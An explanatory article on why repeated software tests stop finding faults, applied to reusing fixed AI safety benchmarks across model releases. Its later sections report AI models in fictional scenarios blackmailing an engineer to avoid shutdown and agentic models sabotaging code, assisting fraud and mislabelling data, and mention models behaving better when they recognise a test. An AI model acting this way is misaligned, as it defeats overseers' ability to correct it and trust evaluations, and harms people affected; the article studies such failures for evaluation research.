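# The Plateau Effect in Software Testing and the Reuse of Fixed Safety Benchmarks Across AI Model Releases

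## What are the plateau effect and a fixed safety benchmark?

In software testing, the plateau effect is the fall in the number of new faults found when people run the same set of tests repeatedly. Testers also call it the pesticide paradox, or say that tests wear out. A fixed safety benchmark is an unchanging set of prompts or scenarios, with a scoring rule, that AI developers use to measure unsafe behaviour in successive models. In both cases, people run an old test on a new version of a program or model, and it can become unclear how much people can still learn from a good result.

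As a simplified example, suppose a company sells an accounting program, and every night a server builds the latest version and runs 4,000 automated tests on it. In the first weeks, dozens of tests fail, and the programmers fix the faults they find. Later, every test passes every night for five months (testers call such a suite "green"), but customers still report faults. The tests are sound, but they cover only what somebody thought to check, and the remaining faults are elsewhere.

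An AI developer might have a list of 1,000 requests that a language model should refuse, such as for help with a poison or with stalking a former partner. Its first model might refuse 870 of them, a later one 985, and the next three about 990 each, so the developer publishes a score of about 99% with each new release. (OpenAI has replaced refusal tests that had reached this state.) Nobody can tell from the latest score whether the newest model is safer than the one before it, or how it would answer a request that is not on the list.

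### Faults, failures and the two jobs of a test suite

The *Certified Tester Foundation Level Syllabus* (Cerquozzi, Decoutere et al., 2024), the introductory syllabus of the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), distinguishes between errors, defects and failures. A person makes an error, which leaves a defect (also called a fault or bug) in the code, and the defect may cause a failure when the program runs that code. Some defects cause a failure every time, some only in particular circumstances, and some never do.

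A test supplies an input and compares what the program does with what it should do. It therefore reveals a fault only if the input triggers a failure and the comparison detects it. Testers use the term "oracle" for the rule that decides whether a test passes. A test suite is a collection of tests, and a suite with thousands of them needs an oracle that works automatically.

After a programmer changes code to fix a fault, confirmation testing checks that the fault is gone, and regression testing checks that the change has not broken something that used to work. Regression testing is needed because some fixes get lost when programmers merge versions, others cover only the narrow case that somebody reported, and a team that redesigns a feature may repeat its original mistake. When programmers fix a bug, it is therefore good practice to write a test that would expose it and to keep that test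 permanently. Cerquozzi and colleagues observe that the number of regression tests generally rises with each release. An old software suite is thus seldom fixed in the way a benchmark is, because teams add new tests while keeping the old ones.

A test suite is used for discovery, which is finding faults nobody knew about, and for regression detection, which is catching the return of a fixed fault or the loss of a behaviour that was once present. Much of the confusion about worn-out tests comes from not distinguishing these two uses.

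Over the five green months, the suite has found no new bugs for about 150 nights, so if the team's goal is discovery, it might do better to work on different tests. If the goal is to detect regressions, 150 green nights may be just what the team wanted, since on most nights nobody has broken anything that used to work. The suite proves useful on the one night when somebody does. One can measure how often ageing tests still fail. However, the log of a green night is the same whether nothing broke or something broke that no test covers.

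### From Beizer's law to "tests wear out"

The idea comes from the American software engineer Boris Beizer's book *Software Testing Techniques*, whose second edition appeared in 1990. Beizer's First Law, which he named the Pesticide Paradox, holds that every method of preventing or finding bugs "leaves a residue of subtler bugs" against which that method is ineffective. The GitHub user textarcana (2011) transcribed the central passage in *Boris Beizer on why test suites wear out*.

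This law is about methods, and it would hold even for a method that was used only once. For example, a tester who checks the edges of permitted ranges might enter 0, 1, 99 and 100 in a field that accepts 1 to 99. That is a good way to find off-by-one mistakes, but she could write ten thousand such tests, all different, and never find a fault that appears only when two users save the same record in the same second.

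Most testers learn the version about repetition. ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level Syllabus* (2019) lists "Beware of the pesticide paradox" as the fifth of seven principles of testing, and explains that the same tests, if repeated, eventually find no new defects. The 2024 edition renames the principle "Tests wear out" and cites Beizer's 1990 book for it. It makes the milder claim that repeated tests become "increasingly ineffective" at detecting new defects. More than a million people had taken the Foundation Level exam by the time the current version of the syllabus was being written in 2022 and 2023.

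The claim about reruns has a simpler explanation. If a test always behaves the same way on the same program, rerunning it on an unchanged program cannot find anything new. If the program has changed, the test can produce a new failure only where the change affects what the test checks. Once programmers have fixed the faults that the first runs exposed, the faults left in the old code are ones that these tests miss.

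The two claims imply different remedies. When a particular set of tests stops finding new bugs, writing more tests of the same kind or varying the data can help. Neither helps with Beizer's residue, which only a different method can address.

*Is there a Pesticide paradox in testing?*, a 2011 blog post by a tester, reads Beizer as warning against reliance on a single method and objects that later writers credit him with an observation about repeated scripts. This reading of the First Law seems right, but the objection is a little unfair to the later writers because Beizer also gave the law a corollary, "Test suites wear out".

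Beizer gives a third reason for the corollary. When programmers hear about their bugs, they change their habits and stop making the mistakes that the suite was good at catching. The better the feedback and the more responsive the programmers, he wrote, the faster the suite wears out. (The blog post quotes the testing consultant Rex Black to the same effect.) On this account, the suite wears out because of what people do with the results, and the number of reruns matters only because each one is another chance to learn. If Beizer is right, a suite whose results the programmers never saw should keep finding faults in their new code for longer. That difference would not follow from the claim about reruns alone.

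Beizer thought this progress carried risks. His Second Law states that software grows in complexity up to the limit of what its makers can manage, so better habits lead to more ambitious programs with subtler bugs. He also warned that a team that keeps no organised statistics on its bugs cannot know how much less effective its test suite has become. As an example, he described a sophisticated software organisation that ships release 3.4, sure that it is its best-tested product ever, and sees it fail worse than any before. Beizer was writing from experience as a practitioner, and he offered a mechanism but no measurements. The ISTQB principle does not provide measurements either.

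Both editions of the syllabus treat automated regression testing as a partial exception, but neither states that regression tests don't wear out. In the 2024 edition, Cerquozzi and colleagues write only that repeating the same tests can be beneficial in some cases, such as automated regression testing. The natural reading is that old regression tests get worse at finding new defects, like any other tests, and that teams keep them to check that changes haven't broken existing features.

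ISTQB's 2019 edition described the benefit more ambiguously, as "the relatively low number of regression defects". A low number could mean that few such defects exist or that the tests find few of them. The second possibility would be a symptom of the problem the principle warns about. The later edition drops the phrase.

### Other plateaus and other paradoxes

"Plateau effect" is a general name for diminishing returns from something that used to work, and people apply it to exercise, learning and drug tolerance as well as to tests. The journalist Bob Sullivan and the mathematician and computer scientist Hugh Thompson popularised the term in their 2013 self-help book, *The Plateau Effect*. The paperback edition, *Getting Unstuck*, is advertised as help with stagnation in diet, work and relationships. According to Publishers Weekly's review of the book, they call the effect a "law of nature".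 That is more a sales pitch than a finding, and it doesn't support any claim about software. A stalled exercise routine and a test suite whose tests all pass have similar curves, but the causes are unrelated.

"Pesticide paradox" is worse, since ecologists already use almost the same words for something else. Their paradox of the pesticides is that spraying a pest can leave more of it. The standard explanation uses a simple model of predators and prey. Let H be the number of pests and P the number of predators that eat them:

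dH/dt = rH − aHP

dP/dt = bHP − mP

Here r is the growth rate of the pest without predators, m is the death rate of the predators, and a and b describe how often predators catch pests and how much they gain from it. Both populations hold steady when H = m/b and P = r/a. If a pesticide kills both species at a rate q, smaller than r, the steady values become H = (m + q)/b and P = (r − q)/a, so the pest population is larger and the predator population is smaller. Growers have seen this in apple orchards, where sprays kill the predatory mites along with the plant-eating ones, and the plant-eaters then multiply.

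As the 2011 blog post points out, repeating a check does not create more software bugs, so the testers' version is not a paradox.

The 2019 syllabus compares worn-out tests to pesticides that stop killing insects after a while. Biologists call this resistance. It is a different phenomenon again, because insects that survive a spray pass on whatever protected them to their offspring, while faults that a test suite misses survive without reproducing.

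"Plateau" also has a second meaning in software testing. O'Reilly's *Effective Unit Testing* describes a "Law of the Two Plateaus", in which programmers reach the first plateau when their tests already cover all the code and adding more brings little benefit. They get past it by paying attention to the quality of their tests. This law concerns the value of writing more tests, not of rerunning old ones.

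Finally, "plateau" can describe benchmark scores, which is the sense readers of AI news are most likely to have seen. When the scores of successive models on one benchmark are plotted, the line often climbs and then flattens. Flattening near the maximum score is called saturation, and it means the test cannot tell the best models apart. The line can also flatten lower, at 60% for example, because the models have stopped improving at the task or because many items have faulty answer keys. If the models have stopped improving, the test still has plenty of room to show a change.

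Testers identify a plateau in software testing by counting new faults, so they have to know which failures nobody had seen before. A benchmark score counts all failures, new or old. Two models that each fail 10 of 1,000 prompts both score 99%, whether they fail the same ten or ten different ones. If the ten are different, the old test has found ten new problems that the score doesn't show.

### How developers make a language model and test it for safety

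A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Developers train it in stages. In pretraining, the computer processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. The resulting model can continue any text but is not yet a good assistant. Developers then adjust the weights further, using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, which makes answers more likely if people or other models rate them highly. A model learns to refuse dangerous requests mostly during this later training. Throughout training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. They test several, choose one, perhaps train it some more, and release it. The next model may start from one of the same checkpoints or from a new round of pretraining.

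An item in a safety benchmark usually consists of a prompt and a rule for judging the reply. The prompt may be a single question ("How do I make this poison at home?"), a long conversation, or a simulated task in which the model controls software tools and could do harm. A scorer applies the rule and has the same role as the oracle in software testing. The scorer may be a program that looks for stock refusal phrases, a person with written instructions, or, very often, another language model with a grading guide. The benchmark score is the share of items on which the scorer judged the model's behaviour acceptable.

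In many software projects, one failed test is enough to hold up a release until somebody explains it. But a developer whose model scores 99% on a safety benchmark ordinarily treats that as a good result, even though the model failed one item in a hundred. Models also vary their wording from run to run, so the same model may pass an item on one run and fail it on the next with no change to its weights.

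Developers publish the scores in a system card, the document in which they report a model's capabilities and safety tests at release. A typical table compares the new model's scores with its predecessor's, and this comparison is the main reason for keeping a benchmark fixed. If the prompts changed between models, nobody could tell whether a difference in scores came from the models or the prompts.

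The two jobs of a test suite carry over to a red-team prompt set, a stored collection of prompts that people or attacker models wrote to draw unsafe behaviour from a model. When a tester first writes a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, the tester has discovered a new failure. The developer trains the model to refuse the prompt and adds it to the collection. The next run of that prompt is a confirmation test. Every run after that, on every later model, is chiefly a regression test, so a score of 99% means that the old attacks mostly still fail. The score is evidence about new attacks only to the extent that they resemble the old ones.

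## Do repeated software tests stop finding faults?

A hypothetical program works out what drivers owe when they leave a car park. The first 30 minutes are free. A longer stay costs $3 for every hour or part of an hour since the car arrived, up to $24. The programmer writes ten tests, all set on the same Tuesday, and runs them three times.

| Test | Length of stay | Correct result | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
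|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | free | pass | pass | pass |
| 2 | 30 minutes | free | pass | **fail** | pass |
| 3 | 31 minutes | $3 | **fail** | pass | pass |
| 4 | 60 minutes | $3 | pass | pass | pass |
| 5 | 61 minutes | $6 | **fail** | pass | pass |
| 6 | 2 hours | $6 | pass | pass | pass |
| 7 | 5 hours | $15 | pass | pass | pass |
| 8 | 8 hours | $24 | pass | pass | pass |
| 9 | 9 hours | $24 | **fail** | pass | pass |
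| 10 | exit time before entry time | error message | pass | pass | pass |

On the first run, three tests fail because of two faults: the program rounds part hours down instead of up, and it has no maximum charge. The programmer fixes both. On the second run, test 2 fails because the program charges for a stay of exactly 30 minutes. That fault was there from the start, but the first run missed it because the program rounded 30 minutes down to zero hours, which cost nothing. She fixes it, and on the third run everything passes. The three runs found two, one and zero new faults.

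Two faults remain. The program compares clock times and ignores the date, so a driver who arrives at 11 p.m. and leaves at 1 a.m. gets the error message from test 10. The program also keeps a record of every calculation in memory, and it crashes on the 5,001st because the memory is full. No test includes a stay past midnight, and the test server restarts the program before each run, so the memory never fills up.

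The owner then asks to charge $2 an hour on Sundays, and the programmer types 20 by mistake. All ten tests still pass because they only cover stays on a Tuesday. Two months later, the owner wants to charge by the half hour on Sundays. The programmer edits the rounding routine, which also applies to weekdays, and now a 61-minute stay on a Tuesday costs $4.50. Test 5, which had passed for months, fails. In this case of regression detection, the test caught a fault that did not exist when the programmer wrote the test.

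In *When Should a Test Be Automated?* (1998), the software consultant Brian Marick explains why old tests catch faults of this kind. He distinguishes feature code, which a tester checks on purpose, from support code, which many features share and testers rarely have in mind. When programmers change feature code, they usually mean to change what it does, so the old test breaks and somebody has to repair it or throw it away. Reruns therefore mostly catch faults in support code that programmers changed for another feature.

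Near-copies of a test therefore add little. Marick describes three tests that withdraw all the money from a bank account, one cent, and all but one cent. They exercise the support code in almost the same way, so either all three will catch a fault there or none will. He also measures the effort of automating tests by the faults missed as a result. Even if automating a test took only 10% more work than running it once by hand, automating ten tests would use up the time for one new test, which might have found a fault.

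### The minefield argument

The best-known argument against rerunning tests compares testing to searching a minefield. James Bach makes it in Satisfice's *Reasons to Repeat Tests* and says a talk by Marick inspired the analogy. Someone who walks the same path repeatedly will find few mines, and Bach notes that this is a great way to avoid them. A modern program is far more complex than a minefield, and even a million tests cover few of the things that can happen to it, so on this argument testers should vary their tests instead of repeating them.

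Marick makes the same point in *Classic Testing Mistakes* (1997), where he lists expecting regression tests to find a high proportion of new bugs as one of the mistakes. He writes that most bugs are in behaviour that is new or that programmers changed on purpose, and that only new tests will catch those.

Microsoft's blog post *The Minefield Myth (Part 1)* accepts the argument against repeating tests when a consultant has to assess a product quickly. But when a team is still building the product, each change can introduce a new fault in code that has already been tested. The post's example is Windows 95, whose developers checked new builds with a nearly fixed suite. Because the code kept changing, the suite kept finding regressions into the final weeks of the project. The post doesn't say how many.

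In the lecture slides *Regression Testing*, Anderson (2011) describes each test as a single point in the space of everything a program might do, and faults as clouds in that space. When programmers change the code, a cloud can move, vanish or break up, and new clouds can appear. When two clouds overlap, one can disappear and leave the other. This happened in the car-park program, where the 30-minute fault showed up only after the programmer removed the rounding fault that overlapped it.

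Bach accepts much of this reply. The Satisfice page lists ten reasons why it can be rational to repeat a test. The first is that a change to the product can "recharge" an old test. Others are that the test takes few resources to run, that chance affects the result, or that a particular failure would be intolerable. Another reason, which Bach labels "benchmark", applies to tests such as speed measurements, whose results are meaningful only when compared with earlier runs of exactly the same test. AI developers have the same reason to keep safety prompts fixed.

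How much of a limited budget to spend on old tests is still disputed. Anderson says regression tests discover about 15% of errors, and Microsoft's *The Minefield Myth (Part 2)* cites unnamed industry reports that put the share below 15%. Both figures look like trade lore, and one may well come from the other. Anderson adds that the errors these tests find are often critical to the quality of the product. The Microsoft post argues that reruns are probably worth the effort if even half of the errors they find are critical faults that would each cost the company $100,000 or more to patch after release.

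### Feldt's study of ageing tests at Ericsson

Feldt (2013), in *Do System Test Cases Grow Old?*, measured how often tests fail as they age. He studied a product of the telecoms company Ericsson in Sweden. The product had more than a million lines of code, mostly Java, and 5,774 system tests, which run the whole product and check its behaviour from outside. Servers ran the tests every night and some of them during the day.

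Feldt took his main data from the three largest groups of tests on the product's main branch. To check whether any pattern held elsewhere, he built a validation set from three random groups of tests on another randomly chosen branch. The main set had 1,040 tests and the validation set had 580. Together, these 1,620 tests were executed 515,941 times.

His method comes from the study of hardware. Engineers plot the failure rate of a component against its age and call the result a hazard curve. Textbooks often draw it in the shape of a bathtub: many failures among new parts, few in middle age, and more again as the parts wear out. Feldt drew the same curve for tests. He started a clock for each test on the day of its first logged run, and for each age *t* in days he calculated:

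h(t) = (tests that failed at age t) / (tests that ran at age t)

Suppose 200 tests ran on the day they were 100 days old, whatever the calendar date, and 14 of them failed. Then h(100) is 7%. Feldt expected "infant mortality", meaning that young tests would fail more often because developers had had less time to harden the product against them. The average rates fit this well:

| Age of test | Main data | Validation data |
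|---|---|---|
| First year | 11.0% | 4.1% |
| Second year | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| Third year | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Fourth year | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The curve never rose again, so it was not bathtub-shaped. The company also kept using its old tests. It retired only 6.4% of the tests in the main set and 1.0% in the validation set, and tests were more likely to run on a given day as they got older.

Feldt also estimated a half-life, the time in which the failure rate falls to half its initial value. He fitted a quadratic curve to each data set and got 373 days for the main data and 161 for the validation data. An exponential curve, which would halve the rate again in each further half-life, fitted the data poorly. In the main data, the rate fell by a larger proportion each year. The second year's rate was 43% of the first year's, the third year's was 28% of the second's, and the fourth year's was 23% of the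 third's. The 161-day figure is doubtful because the validation curve that Feldt prints, 7.89 − 0.016t + 0.000007t² per cent with t in days, takes about 280 days to fall by half.

Feldt stresses that the data come from one product at one company. He had only records of passes and failures, and nobody traced the failures to faults, so an 11% failure rate does not mean an 11% chance of finding a new fault. A fault that broke five tests and stayed in the product for three weeks of nightly runs would count as about a hundred failures. A new test for a half-finished feature might fail every night until the feature worked.

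Feldt did not follow any test through all four years, because the main data cover two years and seven months of test runs and the validation data only about seven months. The rates for old and young tests therefore come partly from different tests. If the team wrote its simplest tests first, the old ones might have failed less often at any age.

### Why a falling failure rate is ambiguous

Even a perfect version of Feldt's curve would not show what had changed. Suppose a program has *n* new faults in a month and its test suite has the same probability *p* of revealing each one. The suite will find *np* of them on average. If it used to find ten a month and now finds one, *n* may have fallen from 20 to 2 while *p* stayed at 50%, which would be excellent news, or *p* may have fallen from 50% to 5% while *n* stayed at 20.

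Feldt describes the effect both ways. To explain infant mortality, he conjectures that developers harden the product, which leaves less for an old test to find, but he concludes that tests become "less effective over time". The data fit both explanations, and both can be true. In the car-park program, test 5 stays just as good at catching weekday rounding faults while it passes for months. Meanwhile the owner adds Sunday prices, and perhaps season tickets later, so the ten tests cover a shrinking share of what the program does.

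The tests themselves can also get worse, a problem Marick describes as "test suite decay" in *Classic Testing Mistakes*. A team changes the layout of a screen, the old tests break, and somebody updates them without knowing what they were for. The new versions pass but check a little less than the old ones, perhaps because they no longer press every button. After enough of these updates, the suite still runs but hardly tests anything.

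Programmers may also run the tests on their own machines and fix what they find before they submit their work. The shared log would then show hardly any failures even though the old tests were catching faults every day. Separating these explanations requires a count of faults that does not depend on the tests, such as customers' complaints or faults that a tester plants on purpose, but Feldt had neither.

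### How often reruns catch real faults

Other researchers have used the records of continuous integration, a practice in which a server builds a program and runs its tests whenever programmers submit changes. *Oops, My Tests Broke the Build* (2017), an analysis of 2,640,825 builds of Java and Ruby projects, concludes that testing is the main reason builds fail. But a failed test doesn't always mean the program has a fault. The test may be out of date, or it may be flaky, passing on some runs and failing on others with the same code.

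Labuschagne, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2017), in *Measuring the Cost of Regression Testing in Practice*, tried to tell these cases apart. Of the 106,738 builds they collected from 61 open-source Java projects, about 18% had failing tests. They then picked out sequences in which one build passed, the next failed and the third passed, and checked what the programmers had changed to fix the failure. If the programmers had changed only the program, the test had caught a fault, whereas if they had changed only the tests, the tests had been wrong.

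The team was able to rerun 935 of these failed builds three times each. It set aside 120 of them (12.8%) as flaky because their reruns gave different results, and attributed 74.1% of the other 815 to real faults. The 74.1% figure includes an estimate for cases where programmers had changed both the program and the tests.

The same study's more useful figure for the plateau effect is the 43.8% of the 815 failures (about 357) in which a change to the program alone broke the build and another change to the program alone repaired it. In these cases, tests that nobody had just edited caught a fault introduced by the latest change, as expected if the reply to the minefield argument is right.

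However, Labuschagne and colleagues do not report how old those tests were. The amount of test code in the 61 projects grew by 268% over the two years, so many of the tests must have been new. The reported share of real faults may also be too high, because they counted a failed build as consistent if it passed all three reruns, even though a flaky test would be expected to produce that pattern. They also left out the fifth of the projects with the most failures and errors and the fifth with the fewest, the latter because those developers might have been testing on their own machines.

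Individual tests seldom failed. Even in failed builds, only 0.38% of test executions failed, and 85% of the tests that ever failed did so only once. A team that deleted every test that had never caught a fault would probably lose many that were about to catch one. Past results can still help somewhat in choosing which tests to skip. Labuschagne and colleagues cite a tool that weighed each test's history of catches and false alarms against the cost of running it. On historical data from Microsoft, it skipped 35% to 50% of tests and let between 0.2% and 13% of defects escape.

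*Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (Memon, Gao and colleagues, 2017) analysed one month of test results from a much larger operation, Google's, in early 2016. The data covered more than 500,000 code changes and 5.56 million "test targets", each of which may be a single test or a whole collection. Of these targets, 91.3% passed at least once and never failed. Only 2.07% both passed and failed. After the team removed the flaky ones, 1.23% of all targets remained, and these had detected a new breakage or a repair.

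That 1.23% amounts to 68,466 targets and covers a single month, and a target that found nothing in that month might have found something in the next. It doesn't show that old tests are nearly useless, although people sometimes cite it as proof. A different figure is more discouraging. Google reports in its slides about the analysis that flaky tests accounted for 84% of the changes from pass to fail, so when an old test began to fail, the most likely explanation was that nothing had broken.

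Memon and colleagues also mapped which parts of Google's code depend on which others. Targets more than ten dependency steps away from a change hardly ever broke, and files that three or more developers had modified within a short time were more likely to cause breakages. So the value of a rerun depends heavily on what has just changed nearby. This can be calculated for a patch because it has a location in the code, unlike the retraining of a language model. The team wanted to keep the tests that always passed but run them less often.

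*Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* (Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts which tests are likely to go from passing to failing. It runs that small group more often so that developers hear about breakages sooner. The paper does not measure whether tests lose value with age, but the system would be pointless if old tests had stopped catching new faults, or if all of them were equally likely to catch one.

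### Long random sequences of tests that already pass

All these studies concern reruns after the code has changed. According to Marick, rerunning a test on unchanged code is a waste of time, except for special kinds such as timing and stress tests. One company built a testing method around such reruns. Kaner, Bond and McGee (2004), in *High Volume Test Automation*, call the company "Mentsville" because it did not want to be named, and describe it as a well-known manufacturer of mass-market devices. They estimated that it had more than 100,000 regression tests in active use.

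Mentsville's engineers took tests that the current version had already passed and ran them one after another in random order until the software crashed or failed in some other obvious way. They called this extended random regression testing. This doesn't increase coverage by the usual measures, since every test has already run. Yet on one recent release it produced 293 reported failures, which the company traced to 74 distinct bugs, including 14 "showstoppers" serious enough to block the release.

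In *An Overview of High Volume Automated Testing*, Kaner explains how a program can pass a test 29 times and fail it on the 30th. Bad data may build up in memory with each test, or the program may gradually run out of memory. Sometimes one processor is still busy with the previous test when the next one needs it. The car-park program has a fault that makes it gradually run out of memory. If the programmer ran her ten tests repeatedly without restarting the program, it would crash at the start of the 501st round.

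Random order helps because some faults depend on the sequence of events. Kaner recalls that the word processor WordStar lost a little memory whenever someone made text bold and then italic, but not italic and then bold. Separate tests of bold and italic could pass for years without revealing the fault.

These results support Beizer's original law about methods better than the later claim that tests wear out. The Mentsville tests could find no more bugs when engineers ran them one at a time on that version, but they found dozens when the engineers ran them differently. Kaner and his co-authors conclude that one type of test can lose power while another does not. Their evidence is a single anonymous company's account of its own practice, and they had no figures on what the same effort would have found with new tests.

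Mentsville's version of the method caught only crashes and similar failures, so a device that kept running but gave wrong answers would have passed. Tracing a crash back through hours of random tests was so slow and expensive that the company did not want to use the method for ordinary bugs. But it eventually required a run of these random tests before a product could move from one release milestone to the next.

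## What does it mean for a test set to lose power?

The power of a test set is the probability that it reveals a fault, or a change of a given size, when one is present. In the earlier example, where a program gains *n* new faults a month and the suite finds *np* of them on average, the power is *p*.

A test set's power depends on what it is used to detect. AdvBench is a public list of 520 harmful requests. If a model complies with 1% of such requests, running all 520 has a 99.5% chance of producing at least one failure. But the developer may want to know whether a new model has halved that rate to 0.5%. On average, the old model would fail about five times and the new one about three, and chance often produces a gap of that size between equally safe models. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts the probability of detecting the improvement at 22.6%. For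 HarmBench, a similar set with 400 items, it is 18.7%. Reaching 80%, which statisticians often treat as the minimum, would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

### What a clean run can show

Suppose a developer draws 1,000 prompts at random from a large pool, and the model handles all of them safely. If the model fails on a share *r* of the pool, the probability of this result is (1 − r)^1000, which is 37% for a failure rate of 0.1% and 5% for a rate of about 0.3%. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.3%, because at any higher rate the model would handle all 1,000 prompts safely less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives approximately the same bound.

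Rarer failures take far more prompts to detect. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A set of 1,000 would show no failures about nine times out of ten, although a service that answered ten million such requests would give about a thousand harmful replies. To reduce the number of prompts needed, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes estimating how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, then using the highest of these probabilities to forecast what will happen with up to a thousand times as many queries.

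The bound also assumes that the prompts are independent. Benchmark authors often write families of prompts from one template, and a model that handles one prompt in a family safely will probably handle the others safely too. Suppose 1,000 prompts come in families of ten, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1. By the standard correction that Kaur applies, they carry about as much information as 530 independent prompts. Marick's three near-identical bank-account tests have the same weakness.

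Because language models vary their replies, a prompt that fails once in 100 attempts will pass all of five attempts 95% of the time. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIR-Bench on a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, once with five replies per prompt and once with 150. The share of unsafe replies barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe reply rose from 771 to 1,554. Five replies per prompt were enough to measure the overall rate but missed about half of the prompts that could fail. Some of the extra failures may be scoring mistakes, since the automated scorer agreed with a human on only 80% of 200 sampled replies. Still, as with Mentsville's random reruns, repeating an old test set revealed new failures in an unchanged product.

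### Four ways to lose power

None of this arithmetic depends on the age of the test set. A developer who reuses a set on one model after another can lose power in four ways:

| What has happened | What the score does | Can the score alone reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The items have become too easy | approaches 100% for every good model | yes, when it is close to 100% |
| The items shaped the model | rises | no, because a real improvement has the same effect |
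| New faults have appeared outside the set | stays where it was | no |
| The model recognises the test and behaves better during it | is high | no, because a safe model also scores high |

### Items that are too easy

Item response theory, a branch of statistics that grew up around school and aptitude tests, gives a way to measure how much an item reveals. It starts from a table of which test-takers passed which items, and estimates an ability θ for each test-taker and a difficulty b for each item. In the version that most of the safety work uses, the probability P that a model passes an item is:

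P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The number a is the item's discrimination, which describes how sharply the probability of passing rises with ability. The information that the item provides about a model's ability is:

I = a²P(1 − P)

An item provides the most information when a model has an even chance of passing it, because the result is then hardest to predict. With a = 1, an item that a model passes 80% of the time provides 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 units of information. If a later model passes the same item 99.8% of the time, it provides only about 0.002 units, or one-eightieth as much. A thousand such items provide about as much information about the later model's ability as 12 or 13 items did at the 80% level.

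A test set can regain lost power. If a future model is much less safe, it is less likely to pass a given item, and that item becomes informative again. A set that every recent model passes can therefore still catch a large regression, though it cannot show further improvement and will probably miss a small decline.

A test set can also be uninformative when models score 80%. Every model might pass the same 800 easy items and fail the same 200 hard ones, so that no item distinguishes between them. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) proves that if a model improves only within a band of difficulty narrower than the largest gap between a benchmark's items, no number of reruns can guarantee that a statistical test will detect the improvement.

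Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted the formula to six safety benchmarks. They measured how many items it takes to rank models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark when a computer chooses each item based on the model's earlier answers. They did not count the informative items. The last column of the table gives the number of items at which the rank correlation with the full benchmark reached 0.90.

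| Benchmark | Models | Items in full | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 |
| WMDP (biology questions) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | more than 3,000 |

On AIR-Bench, SafetyBench and WMDP, a few highly discriminating items provided most of the information, and the vast majority provided very little. Information was spread more evenly across SimpleSafetyTests. Oddly, about 556 randomly chosen SafetyBench items achieved what the adaptive method could not with 3,000.

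The 5,688 AIR-Bench items left out of the six-item subset can still be useful. About 50 random items did nearly as well as the chosen ones, which suggests that many items provide some information but overlap with one another. The ranking task was also fairly easy, because Spagliardi and colleagues checked their method by ranking ten models at a time, and models from different developers and years can differ a great deal. Telling whether a new release is slightly worse than its predecessor takes more items. A developer who kept only six would also lose thousands of regression tests for particular faults.

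The number of items that look informative depends on which models are tested. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied eight benchmarks and 192 models, ranging from a billion weights to about a trillion. They discarded items with no usable answers and items on which every model got the same result, but these made up only 188 of 5,255. An item that only the weakest models fail would have stayed in, even though it would be almost useless for distinguishing two leading models. The researchers also caution that the items in their shortened tests may not stay informative for future models.

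On the Anthropic Red Team set of attacks written by people, 67 of the 77 models scored above 95%. Spagliardi and colleagues report that their ability estimates still separated these 67, with values from 1.19 to 6.06. The estimates add less than this range suggests, because the raw scores can already show large differences. In their example, two models differ by nearly five units of ability, but their scores of 95.7% and 99.9% already mean about 43 failures in 1,000 against one. If two models scored 99.8% and 99.9%, the estimates would be based on very few failures.

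Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, built an index that measures this kind of saturation from published scores.

### Items that shaped the model

The 0.3% bound holds only if the model was finished before anyone drew the prompts, or at least did not depend on them. That condition fails when a developer trains the model on the prompts, when copies accidentally get into the training data (contamination), or when the developer chooses a checkpoint by its test score.

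Suppose a model fails 5% of prompts of a certain kind. Its developer trains it on 800 of the 1,000 such prompts in a benchmark until it passes all 800, but the training does not carry over to other prompts. The model will still fail about 10 of the remaining 200, so its score rises from 95% to 99%. Its users, who write their own prompts, still see a failure rate of 5%. A model that had become five times safer would also score 99%, and only testing on new prompts of the same kind could distinguish the two.

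Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, saw something similar. It had tested models in fictional scenarios in which some of them blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's summary of work by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), training on prompts very similar to those scenarios significantly reduced the blackmail rate. But it did not improve the model's results on a separate alignment assessment held out of training. Other training, including on documents about the principles Claude should follow, also improved the model's behavior in situations very different from the tests. So a better score after training may or may not reflect a general improvement.

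Test items that influenced a model's development still work as regression tests, but the developer can no longer use the pass rate on them to estimate the pass rate on new items.

### Faults outside the set

If a model safely handles 1,000 random English questions about poisons, its failure rate on such questions is probably below 0.3%. But it could still fail on all of the same questions in Zulu, or on every task in which it controls a computer.

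This can be true of a new test set as well as an old one, but reuse makes it worse when the product grows, as the car-park program did when it gained Sunday prices. Similarly, a developer may give a chatbot the ability to run code and send emails but keep testing it with a set of single questions written before it could do either.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four failures of this sort. A year after reporting the blackmail scenarios, the researchers found that leading models acting as autonomous agents sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. A developer who only reran the blackmail scenarios would have missed all four.

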